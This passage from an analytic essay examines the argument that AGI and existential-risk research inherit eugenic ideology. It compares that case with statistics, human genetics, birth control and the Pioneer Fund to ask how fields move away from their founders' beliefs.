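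Torres says that some of the most respected effective altruists and longtermists express or tolerate these views, though not everyone in either group holds them. Evidence about prominent people can support this limited claim. Leaders deserve particular attention because they hire staff, advise donors and write the texts that students read. If several of a field's leaders believed that some races were less intelligent, Black researchers would have good reason to stay away, even if nobody else in it agreed.

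Examples alone can't show that such attitudes are widespread. Torres remarked in the conversation with Gebru that once you start looking for discriminatory attitudes, they pop up everywhere. But anyone who searches thirty years of emails, tweets and podcasts by hundreds of people will find some appalling remarks, and would probably find some among economists or surgeons too. Readers can't tell whether the rate is high without knowing how many people the search covered and what it would have found in other fields.

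A researcher could do better by choosing 100 authors at random from recent papers on existential risk, reading what each has published, and doing the same for 100 authors in a neighbouring field. Suppose none of the first 100 had written anything racist. If 3% of the field had done so, the chance of choosing none of them would be about 5% (0.97^100), so the researcher could be fairly confident that the true share was below 3%. If 15 of the 100 had written such things, and only two in the other field, Gebru and Torres's third step would look very strong.

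Even this would count only what people are willing to publish. When Alexander wrote in private that claims about group differences were "probably partially correct", he asked the recipient never to tell anyone. An anonymous survey, or interviews with people who left the field, might reveal attitudes that don't appear in published papers.

### Is AGI a eugenic project?

Even if the first three steps were sound, the fourth would need further evidence, because prejudiced people can work on projects that have nothing to do with their prejudices. Gebru and Torres connect the prejudices to the project mainly through intelligence. In their view, the eugenicists' obsession with breeding cleverer people survives as an obsession with building a cleverer machine. *Whose Safety?* adopts this argument, saying the bundle relies on the early eugenicists' conception of IQ.

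Eugenics and the effort to build AGI both treat intelligence as a quantity that it is good to have more of. But eugenicists ranked people and tried to control who had children, and an engineer can build a reasoning machine without doing either. Some engineers want AGI because they hope for posthumans, and others because they hope to cure diseases or get rich. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people working on AGI may not know how close they are to these ideologies. That makes it even more necessary to show, company by company, that these ideologies influence what people build.

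*Whose Safety?* also says that fear of an AI apocalypse drives the bundle's members to be the first to develop AGI. This fits some people who founded AI companies because they thought others would be less careful, but not Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to develop AGI.

Gebru and Torres's most practical objections to AGI don't depend on eugenics. According to the abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can test a system that has a specific purpose but can't properly test one that is supposed to do everything. According to Jaiswal's summary, AGI projects also consume enormous resources, and companies that call themselves safety organisations can use the title to avoid responsibility for harm they are already causing. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with narrow, well-defined uses. Many existential-risk researchers would agree, including some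 whom Gebru and Torres count among the eugenicists' heirs.

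## What happened to other fields whose founders had an ideology?

Statistics descends from eugenics much more directly than AI research does. Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, also devised correlation, the standard measure of how closely two quantities vary together. Karl Pearson and then Ronald Fisher, who did the most to turn such ideas into a mathematical discipline, held the same professorship of eugenics. Yet doctors can use their methods in drug trials today without anyone suspecting them of supporting eugenics.

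If critics count the extropian past against existential-risk research, they need to explain why the same reasoning doesn't discredit drug trials, which rely on statistics. Defenders who cite the history of statistics need to show that their own field has changed as much. We can compare such fields by asking what the founders believed, whether those beliefs shaped their methods, what separated the field from the ideology, and what remained of it.

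### Statistics

The founders of statistics were open about their belief in eugenics. In a 1907 lecture at Oxford, Pearson complained that growing human sympathy had stopped almost every form of "racial purification", according to Clayton's *The “Correlation” Between Statistics and Eugenics* (2024). In November 1911 Fisher, then a 21-year-old student, told the Cambridge eugenics society that only ten generations separated Shakespeare from Darwin, and invited his classmates to imagine a race that combined the qualities of such men (ProSocial World, 2021). The Eugenics Education Society later paid him £100 a year for about a quarter of his working time. He wrote several of his important early papers in its offices, according to Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues' *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (2026).

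In *Statistics in Britain 1865–1930* (1981), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that eugenics both motivated the founders' statistics and affected its content. His best example is a quarrel between Pearson and his former student George Udny Yule over tables like this one, which shows what happened to patients in an 1893 smallpox epidemic.

| | Recovered | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 1,562 | 42 |
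| Unvaccinated | 383 | 94 |

About 3% of the vaccinated patients died, compared with 20% of the unvaccinated. The two men disagreed about how to express the strength of this association in a single number. Galton designed his correlation for measurements such as height, but here the only outcome was whether a patient lived or died.

Pearson's solution, published in 1900, is now called the tetrachoric correlation. He imagined a continuous quantity behind each division in the table, such as the severity of the illness and the patient's degree of immunity. He assumed these hidden quantities followed the bell-shaped normal distribution, and patients died if the illness passed a certain severity. He then worked out how strongly the hidden quantities would have to be correlated to produce the four numbers in the table. For smallpox, the correlation is about 0.6.

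Yule preferred to use the counts themselves. If *a* and *b* are the numbers in the top row and *c* and *d* those in the bottom row, his coefficient, described in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), is

Q = (*ad* − *bc*) / (*ad* + *bc*)

It equals 0 when there is no association and 1 or −1 when the association is complete. For the smallpox patients it is about 0.8. In 1912 Yule discussed a third measure, the phi coefficient, which treats each outcome as a 0 or a 1 and gives about 0.3.

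Ekström (2011) quotes some of the exchange in *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate*. Yule objected that everyone who had died of smallpox was "equally dead", so it made no sense to imagine degrees of death. Pearson and his colleague David Heron replied in almost 200 pages, and asked whether Yule saw death as "the addition of one unit to recovery".

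MacKenzie argues that Pearson persisted because eugenics required him to compare traits. Pearson wanted to show that people inherit mental ability as strongly as height, but teachers could only sort children into categories. Suppose teachers judge 600 pairs of brothers and find both above average in 200 pairs, both below average in 200, and only one above average in the other 200, the elder in half of those. The phi coefficient is then 0.33 and Yule's Q is 0.6, while Pearson's tetrachoric correlation is 0.5, about the same as the ordinary correlation between brothers' heights. Of the three, only Pearson's can be fairly compared with the correlation for height, and only if the hidden bell curve it assumes is real. Yule, who was not campaigning for eugenics, had less need for such a comparison.

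Pearson did make such comparisons. In 1904 he analysed teachers' ratings of thousands of pairs of siblings and concluded that children inherit mental traits about as strongly as physical ones. He then warned that Britain was no longer breeding intelligence as it once had. But siblings share a home as well as parents, so no coefficient calculated from their ratings could show that heredity made them alike.

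Magnello (1999), in *The Non-Correlation of Biometrics and Eugenics*, replies that Pearson's eugenics laboratory relied mainly on family pedigrees and death rates. Pearson took charge of it in 1907 as a favour to Galton, and kept it separate from the laboratory where he developed his statistics. He also insisted that the tetrachoric correlation was suitable only for certain kinds of data. In *Karl Pearson and the Origins of Modern Statistics*, Magnello denies that problems of eugenics motivated Pearson to create his statistical methods.

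MacKenzie could accept most of this, because one use can shape a tool even if the laboratory spends most of its time on something else. Magnello also describes a 1910 lecture in which Pearson compared correlations of 0.43 to 0.65 between siblings' physical traits with correlations of 0 to 0.11 between children's traits and their surroundings. He concluded that the environment had less than a fifth of the influence of heredity. MacKenzie thinks Pearson wanted comparable coefficients so that he could make this kind of argument.

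The coefficient's medical uses are a better reply. Pearson illustrated it with smallpox, and in 1904 he applied it to typhoid inoculation (the James Lind Library's *A statistical note on Karl Pearson's 1904 meta-analysis* reanalyses his figures). Someone who cared only about vaccines might have wanted the same tool. Ekström adds that, for given row and column totals, each value of phi corresponds to exactly one tetrachoric value, and both are zero when there is no association. So either can show whether vaccination goes with survival. But the choice matters when comparing intelligence with height, because that comparison depends on the size of the coefficient.

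MacKenzie's case is weaker for Fisher. The geneticist A.W.F. Edwards reviewed the book in 1981 and thought its social theory unnecessary. In *Hereditary Genius*, he quotes MacKenzie's admission that what was new in Fisher's statistics generally needs some other explanation. Edwards's explanation is that Fisher was "very, very clever". That helps to explain why Fisher solved hard problems, but not why he chose the ones he did.

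Eugenics probably did influence that choice. In a 1918 paper, Fisher showed that many genes acting together could account for the resemblance between relatives, and introduced the term "variance". *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* (Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) points out that the paper never mentions eugenics. But Aylward and colleagues report that in 1919 Fisher explained why this result was good news for eugenicists. It left little for the environment to explain, so only selective breeding seemed able to bring lasting improvement.

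Other people then found uses for the methods. From 1919 Fisher worked at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station, where he developed ways of testing fertilisers and crops. He divided a field into plots and assigned the treatments at random, so that only chance could give one of them the better soil. Farmers could see from the harvest whether a fertiliser worked, regardless of their views on eugenics. University College London (UCL) also separated statistics from eugenics when Pearson retired, over his objections. In *Emancipation through interaction*, Louçã (2009) credits eugenics with providing the impulse and the institutions for modern statistics, but says the discipline later became independent of it.

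The tetrachoric correlation is still used. The manual for Stata, a widely used statistics program, includes examples in which users can simulate data with a known correlation and check whether the method recovers it. The result doesn't depend on whether the user supports eugenics.

Clayton thinks researchers have also kept a worse habit, inferring cause from correlation as Galton, Pearson and Fisher did, and argues that the founders deliberately made correlation easy to misunderstand. Researchers do still make this mistake, but it is doubtful that the founders intended it. Anyone with a favourite theory and some data is liable to make it, and by 1900 Yule was already looking for misleading associations by holding a third factor constant.

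### Taking down the names

In 2020 several institutions stopped honouring these men. UCL took Galton's and Pearson's names off its lecture theatres, and a committee representing the main North American statistical societies retired an award named after Fisher. At Gonville and Caius, his old Cambridge college, undergraduates petitioned against a window installed in his honour in 1989. *A Backwards Book*, from Oxford's Faculty of History, records that the college council voted three weeks later to remove it.

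Bodmer and his six co-authors said they wanted neither to defend nor to attack Fisher's views, though they concluded that nobody should dishonour him for them. They argued that Fisher worried about the birth rates of social classes, not races, that he wanted sterilisation to be voluntary, and that he worked closely with Indian statisticians. Bodmer, who had come to Britain as a refugee from Nazi Germany, was one of Fisher's last graduate students. He and his co-authors also corrected a critic, the historian Richard Evans, who had written that Fisher thought 17% of British people were "defective". The figure was Fisher's estimate of how far one generation of sterilisation would reduce the number of people with a mental disability.

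Some of Bodmer and colleagues' evidence counts against Fisher, however. He sat on a government committee that proposed voluntary sterilisation but would have let a guardian consent for someone who could not. In 1952 he told UNESCO that human groups differ in their inborn capacity for intellectual and emotional development. A few years earlier he had written a reference for Otmar von Verschuer, a geneticist deeply involved in Nazi race policy. In it he said that the Nazis had sincerely wished to benefit the German "racial stock" by eliminating "manifest defectives", and that he too would have supported such a movement. Bodmer and colleagues quote this letter and suggest that Fisher may have been naive.

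Joe Cain, a historian at UCL, approved when a centre for computational biology there dropped Fisher's name. In *What's Wrong With Fisher?*, he argues that naming a centre after Fisher appears to celebrate his eugenics, even if the intent is to celebrate only his mathematics, and that Bodmer and colleagues missed this. That is a sensible reason for renaming the centre, but it has no bearing on the mathematics. The statistician Andrew Gelman went further in *RA Fisher and the science of hatred* (2020), calling racism "the main gig" of statistics. That is a fair description of some of Pearson's work, but it is hard to apply to Fisher's fertiliser trials.

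### Human genetics

Many early geneticists regarded eugenics as the practical application of their science. Reginald Punnett ended a 1905 textbook by writing that "Education is to man what manure is to the pea", meaning that it might improve the individual but not the offspring. William Bateson, who named genetics and helped found Britain's Genetical Society in 1919, broadly approved of the eugenicists' aims but kept his distance from the Eugenics Education Society, mainly to protect the young science's independence.

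His successors were equally careful. In 1934, after *The Times* quoted a Nazi official on percentages of "Jewish blood", a rabbit breeder proposed that the Genetical Society's committee be free to comment publicly on such claims about heredity. The members rejected the proposal by ten votes to five.

The geneticists' mathematics turned out to be useful to both sides. In 1917 Punnett considered what would happen if a government prevented everyone it called "feeble-minded" from having children. He assumed that the condition was recessive, meaning that people have it only if they inherit an altered copy of a gene from both parents. If a fraction *q* of all copies are altered, then *q*² of the population is affected. After *n* generations in which no affected person has children, the fraction of altered copies is

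*q* / (1 + *nq*)

If 1 person in 100 is affected, *q* is 1/10. After one generation it is 1/11, so 1 person in 121 is affected, a fall of 17%. Progress soon becomes very slow, because most altered copies belong to healthy carriers. Punnett calculated that reducing the condition from 3 in 1,000 people to 1 in 100,000 would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years.

Opponents of eugenics cited this as proof that sterilisation was futile. Punnett, a eugenicist, concluded that somebody should find the carriers and stop them from having children too. Fisher used the same assumptions in 1924 to emphasise the early gains, 17% in one generation and over 40% in three. He added that affected people tended to marry one another, which would speed up the gains. The Eugenics Society distributed thousands of copies of his article, but Parliament rejected its sterilisation bill in July 1931 by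 167 votes to 89.

The formula was correct, but both men had applied it to a category that hardly made sense biologically. "Feeble-mindedness" covered people with many different conditions and some with none. Lionel Penrose, a doctor, spent years examining 1,280 patients and in 1938 reported many causes, some of them environmental. He later used Fisher's own method of dividing variance to argue that family resemblances in intelligence were much weaker evidence of heredity than eugenicists supposed.

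*Eugenics and the Modern Synthesis, Part I*, an essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, claims that eugenic ideology is built into modern evolutionary theory because the theory treats organisms as passive objects of their genetic fate. Penrose's work on phenylketonuria makes this hard to accept. This recessive condition can severely damage the brain, but doctors now prevent most of the harm with a special diet. People could therefore accept the genetics without being fatalistic about the patient.

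In 1945 Penrose succeeded Fisher as Galton Professor of Eugenics, a title that embarrassed him so much that he avoided the department's headed notepaper. He became editor of its journal, the *Annals of Eugenics*, which Pearson had founded in 1925 with a subtitle about "racial problems". Fisher had changed the subtitle to one about human populations, and Penrose changed it again before renaming the journal *Annals of Human Genetics* in 1954. According to an editorial note, the journal had published almost nothing but human genetics in recent years, so the new title reflected a change that had already happened. The terms of Galton's bequest delayed the department's renaming until 1963.

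By then its researchers were working mainly on medicine and biology. Doctors judged a discovery by whether it helped to diagnose or treat patients, rather than by whether it improved the national stock. But Aylward and colleagues warn against the comforting story that better science ended eugenics. Sterilisation programmes continued in the United States and Canada after the war, and eugenicists often adopted new findings for their own ends. Penrose had good evidence, but he also had a professorship, a journal and a supportive provost.

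The American Society of Human Genetics published a report on its own history in 2023 and apologised for past harms. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Eugenics, racism and injustice* (2023), the report covers eugenics, screening for sickle cell disease, racial stereotypes about intelligence and misinformation about men with an extra Y chromosome. Some of the harm came well after geneticists had stopped using the word "eugenics". Researchers wrongly linked the extra Y chromosome to violent crime in the 1960s, and the worst sickle cell programmes date from the early 1970s.

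### Birth control

Margaret Sanger opened the first birth control clinic in the United States in Brooklyn in 1916, and later founded the organisation that became Planned Parenthood. As a nurse, she had seen poor women die after trying to end their own pregnancies. She also argued that birth control would reduce the number of "unfit" children, and supported sterilising some disabled people. In 1919 she wrote that most eugenicists thought a woman's first duty was to the state, whereas she thought the woman herself was the best judge of when to have a child.

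In May 2019 Justice Clarence Thomas used this history in an opinion in *Box v. Planned Parenthood*. Indiana had banned abortions sought because of the race, sex or disability of the fetus. The Supreme Court declined to review the ban, and Thomas agreed but wrote separately to warn that abortion could become a tool of eugenics. He argued that the birth control movement had developed alongside eugenics and laid the foundations for legal abortion. He acknowledged that Sanger distinguished contraception from abortion, but thought her eugenic arguments applied even more strongly to abortion.

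Gebru and Torres's argument that AGI continues a eugenic project has much the same form as Thomas's, though their politics are very different. In both cases, a critic traces a chain of organisations and ideas from eugenicists a century ago to something that people want to do now. Readers who find one argument convincing and the other absurd should be able to say which step is stronger in the one they like.

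Historians mostly disputed the connections Thomas drew between eugenics and abortion. Paul Lombardo, who has studied American eugenics for decades, told the *Washington Post* that he had never found a leader of the movement who publicly supported abortion. Thomas did have one example that was awkward for his opponents, Alan Guttmacher, a president of Planned Parenthood who had endorsed abortion on some eugenic grounds. Adam Cohen, whose book on forced sterilisation Thomas cited repeatedly, objected in *The Atlantic* that Thomas had misused the history. The eugenicists wanted to control other people's reproduction for the sake of the population, whereas a woman who has an abortion is deciding about her own life.

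These replies are good, but they do not settle the question Indiana's law raised. Thomas also pointed out that in some countries most women who learn that a fetus has Down's syndrome have an abortion. A person with Down's syndrome might find that troubling without having heard of Sanger, and someone else might think Sanger's eugenics appalling and still defend the women's right to choose.

When the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the majority cited Thomas's opinion in a footnote that mentioned arguments about the motives of abortion's early supporters. The majority agreed with Thomas about abortion but did not rely on his history. It said it did not question the motives of either side, and it based its decision on other grounds.

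Sanger's ideology could have a terrible effect on how officials used contraceptive methods, though it had little effect on the methods themselves, since a diaphragm works the same way whatever its inventor hoped for. In 1973 staff of a federally funded clinic in Alabama had two Black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, aged 14 and 12, sterilised. Their mother, who could not read, had signed a form she believed was for contraceptive injections. The family's lawsuit led to federal rules on consent.

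Millions of women used birth control for their own reasons, and feminists argued, as Sanger had, that women should judge for themselves whether to use it, without repeating her eugenic argument about the "unfit". Planned Parenthood's New York branch removed her name from its Manhattan clinic in 2020. In 2021, the national organisation's president wrote that it was done making excuses for its founder.

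### A case where the ideology stayed

In 1937 Wickliffe Draper, heir to a textile-machinery fortune, set up the Pioneer Fund in New York. Its charter proposed to help educate children descended mainly from white settlers of the original American colonies, and to support research on heredity and "race betterment". The fund's first president, Harry Laughlin, had written a model sterilisation law that influenced American states and Nazi Germany.

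As human geneticists were abandoning eugenics, some of those who disagreed founded a journal, *Mankind Quarterly*, which first appeared in 1960. Its founders included Reginald Ruggles Gates, a botanist to whom Fisher had written in 1954 deploring "propaganda in favour of miscegenation", and Henry Garrett, a psychologist who had testified in court in support of racially segregated schools. Verschuer, for whom Fisher had written the reference, joined its board of advisers.

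The same people filled several roles for decades. The Pioneer Fund gave large sums to the anthropologist Roger Pearson, who ran *Mankind Quarterly* from the late 1970s. The psychologist Richard Lynn received Pioneer grants, edited the journal and became the fund's president in 2012. Researchers could therefore get money, a place to publish and favourable citations without persuading anyone outside the group.

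The ideology also affected the methods, mainly through the choice of evidence. Lynn published estimates of national average IQ, with very low figures for Africa. In 2010 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues systematically reviewed the African studies and found a considerably higher average. Lynn, they found, had left out many higher-scoring samples without following a consistent rule. They also questioned whether tests designed for Western children measured the same thing in Africa.

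The fund also supported respectable science, as its defenders point out, including the University of Minnesota's study of twins raised apart. This supports distinguishing a donor from the results it funds. Scientists with other donors could check the Minnesota findings by studying other twins. Lynn's figures circulated mostly among people who wanted to believe them, though they sometimes reached a wider public. The journalist Charles Lane pointed out in 1994 that *The Bell Curve* cited five articles from *Mankind Quarterly*.

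### Does a new name show that anything has changed?

The Pioneer Fund also changed the wording of its charter in 1985, removing "white" and replacing "race betterment" with "human race betterment", but it kept funding much the same research.

The American Eugenics Society became the Society for the Study of Social Biology in the early 1970s. Frederick Osborn, who had led it for years, explained that eugenic changes were happening for other reasons, and that calling them eugenic would more often hinder than help them. Gleiberman accuses the transhumanists of almost exactly this. Osborn's explanation is much better evidence that he still supported eugenics than the name change, which would have looked the same if he had rejected it.

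Britain's Eugenics Society became the Galton Institute in 1989 and the Adelphi Genetics Forum in 2021. In The Biologist's *Adelphi Genetics Forum* (2023), it describes itself as a learned society of about 500 members that promotes research and public discussion of human heredity. The first name change is weak evidence of a break with the past, since the new name honoured the founder of eugenics. Finding out what changed besides the name would require comparing what the society funded in 1960, 1990 and 2023.

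Penrose's renaming of the *Annals* is more convincing because the journal's contents had already changed, as anyone can check in the back issues. When judging a new name, it is therefore most useful to ask what people were already doing when they adopted it.

The founders' organisations changed their names as well. The World Transhumanist Association began calling itself Humanity+ in 2008 and remained openly transhumanist. The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, about a decade before it began campaigning against superintelligence. So its new name isn't evidence that Yudkowsky had changed his mind by then, although he later did.

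### What separates a field from its founders?

Four things seem to have helped the fields that changed. Outsiders could test the results, newcomers arrived with other purposes, money came from new sources, and institutions eventually examined their own past in public.

| Field | Outside tests | New members | New funders | Open reckoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Strong | Many, from every science | Many | Late, mostly from 2020 |
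| Human genetics | Strong | Doctors and biologists | Medical funders | Late, with an apology in 2023 |
| Birth control | Strong for the methods | Feminists and doctors | Governments and patients | Late, from 2020 |
| Pioneer Fund race research | Often failed | Few outsiders | Few | None |
| Existential-risk research | Weak for its main forecasts | Many since about 2015 | Some | Little |

The reckonings came decades after statistics and human genetics had become independent of eugenics, so they can't have caused the separation. They may still have changed who felt welcome in a field. The other three factors probably mattered more, and outside tests may have mattered most, since they gave newcomers a way to show that the founders were wrong.

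Existential-risk research does worst on outside tests. Suppose one forecaster thinks the risk of human extinction over the next century is 10%, another thinks it is 1%, and we start out thinking each equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the next ten years, the first forecaster will have given that outcome a probability of about 98.95% and the second about 99.9%. We should then think the first forecaster 49.8% likely to be right instead of 50%. We would learn almost nothing from that decade, and less than a farmer learns from comparing fertilisers for one summer. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to record the result.

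People can test forecasts about the steps that might lead to a catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and people with excellent forecasting records about many such questions. The typical expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the typical forecaster at 1%. Both groups thought it unlikely that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but two companies' systems did so that July. Both groups did badly on this test of their views about AI's abilities, but we can't infer from it which group is closer to the truth about extinction, because an AI can be excellent at mathematics and harmless.

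Some premises can't be tested. Penrose could investigate whether mental disability was mostly inherited, but no survey or experiment could show whether a future full of posthumans would be better than a long future of ordinary people. If researchers inherited a judgement about this from the extropians, better data will not remove it.

**New members.** The field does much better here, since volcanologists, biologists and computer scientists with no link to the extropians now work on its problems. But the number of newcomers matters less than what they can change. Penrose could rename a journal because he edited it and redirect a department because he ran it. A volcanologist on a two-year grant can do excellent work while others still decide what counts as an existential catastrophe.

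Governments now pay for some existential-risk research. In 2023, for example, Britain set up a state institute to test advanced AI models. But a large share of the private money still comes from a few wealthy donors, several of whom became interested through the founders' arguments. The field has nevertheless been far more open than the Pioneer Fund's circle. Researchers at its institutes have published severe criticism of its assumptions, and outside sceptics read and answer its papers.

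The responses to Bostrom's email concerned only him, and Oxford did not publish its investigation. No leading organisation in existential-risk research seems to have commissioned a report like the geneticists', with historians free to search its archives. Such a report would be fairly cheap, and many of the people involved are still alive to answer questions.

Existential-risk research is also young, and Bostrom's paper on existential risks appeared only in 2002. When human genetics was that young, the Genetical Society was declining to criticise the Nazis. Statisticians were still honouring Fisher with new windows in 1989, more than seventy years after he wrote his early papers in the eugenicists' offices. Critics could reply that a field whose researchers advise governments about the end of the world should not take seventy years to deal with its founders' ideology.

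### The danger of choosing the successes

Defenders compare their field with statistics, which is famous because it succeeded, but many other fields with ideological founders failed. Phrenologists, for example, claimed to read people's characters from the shapes of their skulls, and hoped to use their findings to reform schools and prisons. They were wrong, even though they had journals, societies and new members for decades.

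Suppose 40 fields began with a strong ideology, new members joined 30 of them, and only ten of those 30 moved away from their founders' beliefs. Reform would then have followed the arrival of new members only a third of the time. But a historian who studied only the ten reformed fields would find new members in every one, and might think that they guaranteed reform.

Adding the Pioneer Fund helps, but one failure isn't enough to correct the bias. It is also an unusual failure, because *Mankind Quarterly* attracted people who disliked what was happening elsewhere in human genetics. Geneticists may look reformed partly because some of the unreformed left to start their own journal. Similarly, if the most committed transhumanists left existential-risk research for organisations that build AI, the field would look more moderate even if none of the remaining researchers had changed their minds.

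All four cases also involve eugenics, mostly in Britain and the United States. A fairer comparison would choose fields by how they began, before looking at how they turned out. A historian could list every scientific society founded between 1880 and 1930 whose first council members mostly belonged to one political or religious movement, then follow all of them for a century. The history of statistics shows that a field can outgrow its founders' ideology, but it would take a study like this to show how often that happens.
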